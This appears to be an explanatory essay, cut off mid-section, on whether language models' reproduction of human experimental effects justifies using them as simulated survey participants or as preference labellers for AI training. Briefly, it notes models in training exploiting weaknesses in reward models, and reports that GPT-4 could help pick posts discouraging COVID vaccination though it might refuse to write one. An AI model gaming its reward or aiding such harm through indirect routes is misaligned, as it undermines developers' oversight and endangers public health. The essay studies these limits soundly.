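# What replicated experimental effects imply for using language models as stand-ins for human preference judgments

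## The inference from replicated experiments to human preferences

A language model given a short description of a voter or a customer, followed by a survey question, will usually return an answer such a person might plausibly give. Since about 2022, social scientists have used this ability to repeat on models experiments originally run on people, and the models often reproduce the direction of the human results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) found a strong correlation between a model's predictions and the real effects across 70 survey experiments in the United States.

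Findings like this one have encouraged two further uses of language models. Developers train AI systems on human judgments about which of two outputs is better, and a model could supply those judgments instead. Governments and companies often want to know what the people affected by a decision would choose, and a model could predict that. Both uses rest on an argument that starts from the replicated experiments but draws a conclusion far beyond what they tested.

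### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer a survey or experiment as a person, or a kind of person, would. The prompt usually contains a description of the person, the material a human participant would read, and the question with its answer options. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the method, gives "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" as an example of such a description. The researcher sends the prompt many times, often with different descriptions, and treats the replies as a sample. A setting called temperature controls how random each reply is, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

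The economist John Horton proposed the practice to his field in 2023 under the name *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), revisits a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. In that study, about 82% of participants judged it unfair or very unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Horton and his co-authors gave GPT-4 the same scenario with descriptions ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and varied the new price from $16 to $100. Left-leaning simulated participants always judged the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair, right-leaning ones objected less, and larger increases generally received worse ratings. They compare such simulations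 to economic theory. Researchers can use them to find out cheaply which experiments are worth running, but must then run those experiments on people.

Political scientists reached a similar idea through surveys. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022; final version 2023) proposed that a model could stand in for specific parts of a population, and called the resulting sets of answers silicon samples. One of its studies used respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. The model was given all but one of a respondent's recorded answers, in the form of an interview, and filled in the missing one. Its answers agreed fairly well with the real ones, though the paper did not take this to mean that a model can simulate a specific individual. The paper had more than 1,300 citations by the time *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*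 (2025) repeated this study with other set-ups to test how far the agreement depends on the researcher's choices. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used experiments instead of surveys, simulating whole samples of participants to try to replicate well-established findings.

### One message in two versions

An invented example shows what such a replication measures and how that differs from the data used to train an AI system. A delivery firm has to tell customers that their parcels are late. Message A gives the new delivery date. Message B gives the same date and adds "We are sorry for the delay." A researcher recruits 400 people, tosses a coin to decide which message each person reads, and asks them to rate it from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.9 for A and 4.7 for B.

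The 0.8-point difference is the average effect, meaning the difference in mean response between people randomly assigned to two versions of a stimulus. Its sign is the effect direction, and here the apology raised the rating. Because a coin toss decided who read which message, the two groups differ only by chance in age, temper and everything else besides the message, so the researcher can attribute the difference in ratings to the apology. Each person i has two possible ratings, Y_i(A) and Y_i(B), and the experiment estimates the mean of Y_i(B) − Y_i(A) over everybody. The researcher can't observe this difference for any one person, because each person read only one message.

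The researcher then repeats the experiment on 400 simulated participants, whose ratings average 4.4 for A and 6.0 for B. The simulated effect has the same direction as the human one, so the simulation succeeds by that test, but the effect is twice as large. Predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

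Suppose the firm wants to train a chat assistant to write these messages. It shows A and B side by side to a rater, who picks B. The firm records this choice between two outputs as a preference label, which it can use to train or evaluate an AI system. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they score the first model's outputs with the reward model and adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers ask for comparisons because most people can pick the better of two replies far more easily than they can write an ideal one.

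The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, set out as follows. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two messages, then

P(rater prefers B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

If 70 of 100 raters pick the apology, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The labels determine only this gap, since adding ten points to both scores would not change the fit. The reward model learns from many thousands of such pairs to score messages that no rater has seen.

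In AI feedback, a language model produces the preference labels instead of a person. If a model replaces the 100 raters and picks the apology 95 times, the gap becomes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, but the incentive to apologise is more than three times as large.

### Why the two uses attract people

The most obvious reason to have models supply the labels is that they are cheaper than people. Because good human labels are expensive to collect, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trains its reward model on the preferences of an off-the-shelf language model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $6 to have models label 1,000 outputs in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on training methods, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers would have cost. Models also save time. A developer who changes the aim of training may have to collect tens of thousands of human labels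 again, while a model can relabel everything at once.

The other use concerns stakeholder choices, meaning what people affected by a decision would choose if asked. Bickley gives the example of a politician who wonders what the public would think of a new tax, and reports growing interest in simulated respondents in polling, market research and public consultation. More ambitious versions would have AI representatives act for people in collective decisions. Anthis and colleagues add that representative human samples are hard to obtain and many people do not respond to surveys, whereas simulations might let a government pilot a large policy change before it affects anyone. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* points out that simulated samples can also serve in studies that would be unsuitable for people.

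Simulations may be unreliable for hard-to-reach groups, even though access to these groups is one of their selling points. Horton and colleagues advise trusting simulations most where the training text covers the setting well, and people whom pollsters struggle to reach have often left little text. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, that synthetic surveys estimate even the general American public's opinions poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

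### The argument in four premises

A researcher who only wants to try out a questionnaire can use simulated participants without any theory of why they work. Anyone who wants their answers to stand in for human ones needs something like the following argument:

1. Language models reproduce effect directions in experiments that researchers have already run on people.
2. So the models have captured what moves human judgment.
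3. So their answers to new questions match the answers people would give.
4. So those answers can replace people's.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim with considerable support. Each later step, introduced by "so", goes beyond what came before. Horton and colleagues make the best case for premise 2. Developers train models on text that includes much of published social science, as well as people bargaining, complaining and explaining their decisions, so a model that learns to predict this text has ample opportunity to learn the regularities behind it. Bickley replies that a good forecast may come from sophisticated pattern-matching, without any grasp of why people respond as they do.

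The difference can matter even when the forecasts are right, as in a case that Horton and colleagues recount. Researchers trained a language model on taxi rides in New York, and it could then give the correct turns between pairs of intersections it had not seen in training. But when they reconstructed the street map its predictions implied, the map left out real streets and included invented ones. The model's accuracy also fell sharply when they added detours. Its success on ordinary routes was therefore poor evidence that it had learned an accurate map.

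A defender could drop premise 2 and argue from the track record alone. Horton and colleagues lean toward this argument when they cite Milton Friedman's view that economists should judge an assumption by its results rather than its realism. But a track record supports predictions only about cases that resemble those in the record, and it is hard to say which cases do without some account of what the model has learned. Horton and colleagues also accept that no statistical procedure can guarantee performance in a new setting without a correct causal model.

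Even researchers who favour the method offer little support for Premise 4. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies at present and list generalisation to new contexts as an unsolved problem, although they also count "training new AI systems" among the method's promises. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* is more critical, describing the substitution of simulated responses for human subjects as unreliable, even though the responses sometimes approximate human behaviour.

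### Four steps the argument needs

Four steps separate the replicated experiment from either proposed use, and joining the two with "so" tends to obscure them. The step from effect to choice is the easiest to miss. The apology experiment compared the ratings of two separate groups, while a preference label records which message one reader picks after seeing both. A mean rise of 0.8 could come from nearly everyone liking the apology slightly better. It could also come from half the readers raising their rating by 2 points and the other half lowering theirs by 0.4, in which case the labels might split evenly.

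The inference from average to individual preferences matters most for stakeholder choices, because a stakeholder is a particular person. A customer whose late parcel contains medicine may want a phone number and find an apology irritating. Another inference is from familiar situations to new ones. The internet is full of apologies for late parcels, so a model has had ample material on how people react to them, but much less on how people react to an apology from a software agent that has just deleted their files.

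Predictions accurate enough for forecasting can still cause problems when used as training labels. A forecaster that errs on only one pair in ten is a good one, but if it supplies the labels, it passes its errors to the reward model. Training then favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. If the labeller overrates apologies, for example, the assistant may learn to apologise for everything. Liu and colleagues describe the general danger that a model in training can exploit weaknesses in its reward model. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

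### Two kinds of AI feedback

The term "AI feedback" covers two different tasks, and the experiments bear directly on only one of them. In principle-applying feedback, the labelling model decides which output better satisfies a written rule. The best-known example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had a model write two responses to a harmful request, then gave a model a multiple-choice question asking which response was best according to a given principle. About ten such principles made up the "constitution". The model's answers served as labels to train a reward model for harmlessness, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

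In people-predicting feedback, the labelling model tries to pick the output that human raters would pick, as in AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues found that a simple GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. But GPT-4's judgments varied less than people's, so the researchers built 13 different simulated raters and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. That makes sense only if the aim is to resemble people, since random mistakes don't help a labeller apply a rule. The researchers wanted the simulated raters only for comparing training methods cheaply before using those methods with real human feedback.

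In the late parcel example, a labeller that predicts people and one that applies a principle can choose different messages. If the customer gave the wrong address and the firm did nothing wrong, most readers may still prefer the message with the apology, and a labeller that predicts people should choose it. A labeller that applies the principle "choose the response that does not mislead the reader about who was at fault" might well choose the plain one. A high score at reproducing psychology experiments would be evidence that a model can predict people, but very little evidence about whether it applies the principle correctly.

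Some principles do require some prediction. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether a single instruction, "do what's best for humanity", could replace a detailed list. A model can hardly follow that instruction without some idea of how people react to things, so evidence from replicated experiments is somewhat relevant to it. But even a perfect prediction that readers will rate the apology higher doesn't establish whether the apology is best for them.

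## How well models reproduce experimental effects

Researchers who say that a simulation reproduced an experiment can mean several things. Suppose the delivery firm now tests four additions to its plain message. It sends each version to 200 readers and compares their ratings with those of 200 people who read the plain message. It then repeats the experiment with simulated participants, and every effect is exactly twice as large as it was with human readers.

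| Addition | Effect on people | Effect on simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Tracking link | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Reason for the delay | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Joke | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The simulation gets all four directions right, but every size is wrong by a factor of two. Its correlation with the human effects is still 1, because correlation measures whether the larger effects in one list go with the larger effects in the other, and is unaffected by a uniform change of scale.

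Agreement on statistical significance is even worse. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If ratings typically lie about 1.5 points from their mean, a difference between two groups of 200 has to exceed roughly 0.3 points to be significant. Only the apology and the tracking link have significant effects among people, while all four additions do among simulated participants, so the two experiments agree on two additions out of four. A researcher could therefore truthfully report a success rate of either 100% or 50% from the same results.

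### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that models reproduce experimental effects comes from a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature*. Their archive contains 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers preregistered all 70, recording their plans before collecting data, which limited how far they could adjust an analysis to get a significant result. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the material in each experiment, then compared the simulated responses across conditions, as one would with human data.

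The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, based on a slightly different count of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. At that correlation, the best straight-line rescaling of the predictions would account for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in the real effects.

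Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high for those that nobody had published or posted by then. In the working paper, it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly higher than for the whole archive. Published results in its training data therefore can't explain GPT-4's success. Well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

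GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are demanding to match because averaging many people's guesses cancels out much of their individual error. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had found something similar for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the real effects, and those of 119 experts 0.87. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so one model's accuracy is a poor guide to another's. According to Bickley, combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the two seem to err in partly different ways.

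Correlations were lower in a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many interventions at once. The lower correlations may be because specialists usually design a megastudy's interventions to achieve the same thing, so the effects are similar and there is less variation to predict.

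Bickley also mentions some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. This and the Pew report's finding that synthetic surveys make especially large errors about Republicans can both be true, because Pew tested estimates of what people think. A model can misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still predict fairly well how much a message will change their views.

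### Significant results that people did not produce

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou tested more experiments and got more mixed results. According to *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Tsinghua University's account of their 2025 study, they ran 156 experiments from five leading journals on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In each original experiment, participants read about an imagined situation, often at work, and responded to it. Between 73% and 81% of the main effects replicated, depending on the model. Some of this success is due to the researchers' adjustments, because they added explanations when a model misunderstood the material and set constraints when it gave identical answers every time.

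A main effect is the effect of one change by itself. An interaction occurs when that effect depends on the circumstances, such as when an apology helps only if the firm was at fault. Hoq and Weninger (2026) note in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that interactions replicated less often than main effects, at 46% to 63%.

The bigger problem is that simulated participants often showed a significant effect where people had shown none. This happened in 68% to 83% of those experiments, depending on the model. Suppose a researcher tests 200 hypotheses, half of them true. If simulations with a model produce significant results for 80 of the 100 real effects and 75 of the 100 that don't exist, only 52% of the 155 significant results are correct, barely more than the 50% of hypotheses that were true to begin with. Human experiments with the same 80% chance of detecting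 a real effect and the conventional 5% false positive rate would produce 85 significant results, of which 94% would be correct.

That calculation may somewhat overstate the models' false positives, because some of them may be real effects that the original human experiments missed with small samples. This is unlikely to explain most of them, however.

Li suggests a reason in the Tsinghua account. Human participants are distracted and differ from one another, while simulated participants are all the same model, so they differ less within each group and more between groups. In the parcel example, suppose simulated ratings typically lie 0.5 points from their mean instead of 1.5. The threshold for significance then falls from about 0.3 points to 0.1, and the effect of giving a reason for the delay becomes significant even if the model predicts its true size of 0.2 points exactly. Running more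 simulated participants lowers the threshold further and costs almost nothing, so significance depends partly on how many the researcher chooses to run.

Published human results aren't a perfect standard either. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers tested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Around half of the findings replicated, often with weaker effects. The two projects covered different studies, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But if a model reproduces 81% of published effects while new human samples often fail to, some of the model's success may come from having learned which results the literature tends to report.

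Replication rates also fell sharply on race, gender and other sensitive topics. The models tended to give ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to developers' safeguards. Simulated participants are therefore likely to show less prejudice than real ones in experiments designed to detect it.

### What guessing would score

A model's success rate at predicting the direction of effects means little unless we know how well a simple guess would do. Researchers usually have some reason to expect a particular result, and they are often right. If 85% of the effects in a collection go the way the researchers predicted, always guessing the predicted direction scores 85% and requires no knowledge of people. A model that scores 88% on the same collection makes a fifth fewer errors than this guess.

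Two forecasters with the same score can also differ greatly in usefulness. If 85 of 100 effects go in the direction researchers predicted and 15 go the opposite way, a forecaster that always gives the predicted direction is right 85 times. A second forecaster that gets 76 of the expected results and 9 of the reversals right has the same score, but only the second can warn a researcher that a promising idea may backfire. A study meant to show skill at predicting direction should therefore report accuracy on the reversals separately.

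A model can often infer the predicted direction of an effect from the materials alone. If an experimental message adds an apology, for example, the researchers presumably expected people to respond better to it. A model can therefore score well on direction by making the same prediction as the researchers.

Small sets of experiments are even harder to interpret. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. When participants decided alone, the simulation matched the human results in direction and significance in all three. When they first discussed the problem as equals or advised a leader, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five directions 11% of the time. The experiments also tested well-known biases,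 such as the effect of presenting the same choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost, whose usual direction was probably in GPT-4o's training data.

Forecasts of effect size can be tested against a stricter baseline than forecasts of direction, and the best recent models beat it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the preregistrations of economic studies and asked them to forecast the results. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that became public after the models' training data ended. With outcomes coded so that positive meant good, she found few negative effects, which suggests that always guessing a positive effect would usually get the direction right. For size, she compared the forecasts with two simple rules, always predicting zero and predicting the average effect in the other papers. On the 21 most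 recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for zero and 0.035 for the average, so it had clearly learned something about which interventions work better than others.

### Right scale, wrong order

All three of Cui's models exaggerated effects, as GPT-4 did in the *Nature* study. The error varies a good deal between models, so it is harder to correct than a uniform doubling, which halving every prediction would fix.

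Hoq and Weninger used data from an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. They turned each human observation into a prompt for three models. The label moved ratings in the same direction in people and in every model. Among people, it explained about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for the other factors. It explained 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2, and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. A test that checked only the direction of the effect would miss that Llama overstated the label's importance more than fiftyfold. Llama also failed to reproduce people's tendency to trust headlines that favour their own political side more than those that favour the other.

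A more serious failure appears in Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a test built from 12 classic studies of thinking, strategic games and social behaviour. They ran ten models, each with up to four kinds of prompt, from no description at all to a full life story, and matched the number of simulated participants to the original samples. One of their scores measures agreement on whether an effect exists. If the human data give a probability p that it does, and the simulated data a probability q, the score in its basic form is

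pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The human effects in these studies are very well established, so p is close to 1 and the score mostly reflects whether the simulation reproduced the effect. The researchers adjusted the formula so that an effect in the wrong direction scores near zero. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.53, and the average was about 0.40.

The other score also accounts for the size of the effects. It multiplies the correlation between human and simulated effects by a scale factor, which falls below 1 when the simulated effects are too large, too small or too spread out. The doubled effects in the parcel example would have a correlation of 1 and a scale factor of about 0.70, so they would score about 0.70. The best model in the benchmark scored 0.265, while a perfect repetition with people would score about 0.93 because of sampling noise. The best model's scale factor was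 0.90, but its correlation was only 0.29, and no model's correlation exceeded 0.31. These models produced effects of roughly the right size overall, but the effects corresponded only weakly to the human effects in the same experiments.

This is almost the reverse of the *Nature* result, where the models ranked the effects well but got their scale wrong. The choice of experiments probably explains much of the difference. Most survey experiments ask people to read something and report an opinion, which is close to what a language model already does. The classic studies include games in which a player must anticipate what others will do, and the models did worst on these. Cui's experiments fall somewhere in between. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between human and simulated effect sizes in Cui's experiments.

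People's actions are also harder to predict than their statements. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment covering 62 countries and 11 interventions. Three small models missed the real effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, while simple regressions fitted to human data missed by 4.3 to 4.4. The errors were largest for environmental action. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people did, with a correlation between belief in climate change and action of 0.39, compared with 0.11 in the human data.

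This was not apparent from the individual simulated answers. They differed from the real participants' answers by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for answers from the regressions. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that produced the most lifelike answers, the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A researcher who judges simulations only by how human the answers look could easily choose one that estimates effects less accurately.

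Models may exaggerate effects less when they predict an experiment's result than when they play its participants. For three recent models in Vivalt's study, a forecast that was 0.10 standard deviations higher went with a real effect about 0.09 higher, so the sizes were nearly right. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A model making a forecast can use its knowledge that most interventions do little, whereas a model playing a participant only answers the question it is given. The same distinction appears in HumanStudy-Bench, where models usually recognised the classic studies but still failed to reproduce them. Vivalt's results are therefore good evidence that models know a lot about experiments, but they do not show that a model playing a person will answer as that person would.

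### Choosing what to test on people

The record supports using simulations to decide which experiments to run, particularly for text-based surveys like those in the *Nature* study. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate". A health agency with fifty draft messages and money to test five could have a model rank them, then test the top five on people. If the model is wrong about one of the five, the agency loses part of its testing budget but does not draw a false conclusion. But it never learns about good drafts that the model ranked too low, so it would be sensible to include one or two low-ranked drafts in the human test. Zhu and colleagues propose similar screening for group experiments, where recruiting and coordinating enough participants is especially expensive.

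Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to examine this kind of selection, pilot testing, and the choice of which published findings most need replicating. They also tested a harmful use. According to Bickley, GPT-4 could help someone identify which existing social media posts were most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine, even though it might refuse to write such a post.

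Exaggerated effects do little harm to a ranking as long as the order is right. They matter much more when a researcher uses a simulated pilot to decide how many people to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations requires about 100 people in each group. If the true effect is half that size, the experiment needs about 400 in each group, and with only 100 it would miss the effect more than two-thirds of the time.

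## What an average effect leaves undetermined

Many of the errors described so far could shrink as models improve. But even if a model reproduced the direction of every effect researchers have measured, that would not show which of two replies people would choose, or how any one person would respond to a change. The direction of an effect doesn't determine either of these, even when all the participants are real people.

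### Right about the apology, wrong about the reply

Suppose the delivery firm has to choose between two replies to customers who complain. Reply A explains at length what went wrong. Reply B offers a small refund without an explanation. The firm also tries each reply with an apology added, and people and a model rate all four versions from 0 to 10.

| Version | People's mean rating | Model's mean rating |
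|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Reply A with apology | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Reply B | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Reply B with apology | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The apology adds 0.5 to people's rating of either reply. It adds 0.9 to the model's rating of A and 0.8 to its rating of B, so both of the model's effects are in the right direction. But people rate B higher than A, while the model rates A higher than B, and adding the apology to both replies doesn't change either preference.

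To see why, write h(x) for people's mean rating of reply x, and h(x) + c(x) for the model's. The error c(x) is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. If the error stays the same when the firm adds an apology, it cancels out of the apology's effect:

[h(x with apology) + c(x)] − [h(x) + c(x)] = h(x with apology) − h(x).

It does not cancel when the model compares the two replies:

[h(A) + c(A)] − [h(B) + c(B)] = [h(A) − h(B)] + [c(A) − c(B)].

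People's preference contributes −0.2 to this difference and the errors contribute +0.4, so the model prefers A by 0.2. The direction of an effect thus survives any constant error attached to an option, however large, but a preference label does not. The label comes out wrong whenever the two errors differ by more than people's real preference, in the opposite direction. (In the table the model also exaggerates the apology's effect a little, but this does not change any direction.)

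Running the model a thousand times would not remove this kind of error, because it is the same every time. The usual experiment would not reveal it either. Experimenters hold everything constant except the one thing they are studying, so their results contain no information about errors in the rest. The four versions form six pairs, and the model picks the reply people prefer in four of them, including both pairs that differ only by the apology. It fails on the two pairs in which both replies have an apology or neither does. A developer who tested it only on adding apologies would find no mistakes.

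These errors matter most when the options are close. If people preferred B by 2 points, a difference of 0.4 between the errors would leave the label correct.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Even when an experiment records choices instead of ratings, its average effect may misrepresent what most people prefer. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two options, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researchers vary at random. Researchers usually report the average change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this average can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference.

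*Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces an example with five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each US party. Three voters care mainly about party and rank the Republican man first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. The other two care mainly about gender and rank the Democratic woman first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Republican man. When a man and a woman from the same party compete, three of the five voters choose the man. Yet the women have the better average rank, 2.4 against 2.6 for the men. Against an opponent drawn at random from the four, a woman's expected vote share is 5 percentage points higher than a man's.

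The average effect suits a party that wants to know whether nominating women tends to gain votes, because it accounts for how much each voter cares. But it is the wrong figure for predicting a contest between two candidates of the same party. Even if a model reproduced the average effect exactly, someone who used it to predict that contest would still name the loser.

### How many people did the message move?

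Suppose the firm asks customers whether they would collect a late parcel from a locker, and 40% of those who read the standard message say yes, compared with 60% of those who read a new message. The average effect is 20 percentage points, but this does not establish that the new message persuaded 20% of customers and left everyone else's choice unchanged.

Every customer belongs to one of four groups. Some would choose the locker whichever message they read, and some would never choose it. Some would choose it only after the new message, so the new message moves them towards the locker. Others would choose it only after the standard message, so the new one moves them away, perhaps because they find it pushy. Call the four shares *always*, *never*, *towards* and *away*. The experiment then gives two equations:

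always + away = 40%

always + towards = 60%

Subtracting one from the other shows that *towards* exceeds *away* by 20 points, but many combinations of shares fit that difference. Since no share can be negative, *always* can be at most 40%, in which case *towards* is 20% and *away* is zero. *Always* can also be zero, in which case *towards* is 60%, *away* is 40% and *never* is zero. The message could have moved anywhere from 20% to 60% of people towards the locker, and from 0% to 40% away from it.

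| Group | Least movement | If the two choices are unrelated | Most movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the locker | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Moved towards it | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Moved away from it | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Never choose it | 40% | 24% | 0% |

All three columns fit the results perfectly, and a larger sample would not help to choose between them. Fan and Park (2006), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, explain why. Random assignment reveals how outcomes are distributed with and without the treatment. But the two groups contain different people, so they don't show how a person's outcome with the treatment is related to the same person's outcome without it. The limits on *always* are a case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which give the smallest and largest possible overlap between two events when only the frequency of each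 is known. If the shares are p and q, the overlap lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q.

Economists met this problem when they evaluated social programmes. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) showed in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a programme's mean impact, not its median impact or the distribution of impacts, unless the programme affects everyone equally. They applied their methods to the earnings and employment of women in an American job training experiment. To get plausible results, they had to assume that women who would do well without the training would mostly also do well with it. That assumption may be reasonable for earnings, but it came from outside the experiment. The published version, Heckman, Smith and Clements's *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and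 Social Experiments* (1997), presents evidence that people's responses to programmes differ in important ways.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose half the firm's customers live in cities, where the new message raises locker use from 10% to 70%. The message must then lower locker use in the countryside from 70% to 50% to produce the same overall figures. Applying the bounds to each half and averaging them shows that the message moved 30% to 50% of all customers towards the locker and 10% to 30% away from it. It therefore certainly put some customers off, although the overall effect is still 20 points. To be useful here, a model would have to get the effects in both halves right, which matching the overall effect doesn't ensure.

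A researcher can show the same simulated customer both messages in separate conversations and count how many customers switch towards the locker. A human experiment cannot do this without the first answer influencing the second. The human results are compatible with any share from 20% to 60%, so if 25% of simulated customers switch towards the locker, the simulation's success in reproducing the 20-point effect is no evidence that 25% is right.

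### The ecological fallacy

Sociologists have known about a similar problem since 1950, when Robinson published *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Many researchers then had data only on areas, such as the percentages of a state's residents who were foreign-born and who could not read. They used correlations between these percentages to draw conclusions about individuals, a mistake now called the ecological fallacy.

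Robinson checked this practice against the 1930 US census, which also had data on individuals. Among people aged ten or over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 among individuals but −0.526 across states, meaning that states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. A likely reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where most of the native-born population could read.

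Robinson's explanation has the same logic as the locker example. A table of literacy against birthplace has four inner cells, and its totals give the percentage illiterate and the percentage foreign-born. Many different values of the inner cells fit the same totals. In the experiment, the 40% and the 60% are the totals, and the four groups of customers are the inner cells. An experimenter cannot look up the inner cells, as Robinson could in the census, because no customer has answered both messages.

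Grouping can also make a relationship look stronger than it is among individuals. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine larger regions. The high correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the results of survey experiments is also based on group figures. GPT-4 may predict other group means very well, but only data on individuals can show how well a model recovers differences between them.

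### Good descriptions, bad effects

In the apology example, a model is right about effects and wrong about people's ratings, but the reverse also happens. In Li and Ji's climate study, the models matched individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, yet their errors on the effects were about twice as large. This can happen because people's answers vary so much. When a typical prediction misses by 25 points, an extra 5-point error across one experimental group barely changes the accuracy on individual answers, but it shifts the estimated effect by the full 5 points.

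Choosing the prompt that best fit people's individual answers made most of the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji had tested the prompts only on people who had seen no intervention, as a government agency would have to do before running its own experiment. The best-fitting prompt gave the model the real answers of six similar people. With that prompt, Claude 3 Haiku's average error in estimating the interventions' effects on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model first work out the person's values and beliefs, reduced the errors in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. But its fit to individual answers was mixed, so a researcher who selected prompts by fit would probably have rejected it.

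A close match to a country's answers was no better a guide to where the effect estimates could be trusted. Of the ten countries whose answers GPT-4o-mini matched most closely, only three were among the ten where it estimated effects best. Li and Ji found the same weak relationship in two more climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. The models they tested were small and all three experiments concerned climate change, so the numbers may not apply to the best current models or to other subjects.

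Another of their tests suggests that the models partly inferred people's actions from their attitudes. They rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. Reversing the message about scientific consensus reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by about 4.5 points, as expected if the model was following the argument. The reversals did not consistently change its estimates of the effect on action.

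### Simulated people who avoid risks

Choices between gambles provide a real case of a model leaning towards one kind of option. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used data from people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing who had made nine or ten choices between lotteries. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and had them make the same choices. They then estimated risk aversion with a standard formula for how much a sum of money x is worth to someone:

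U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r).

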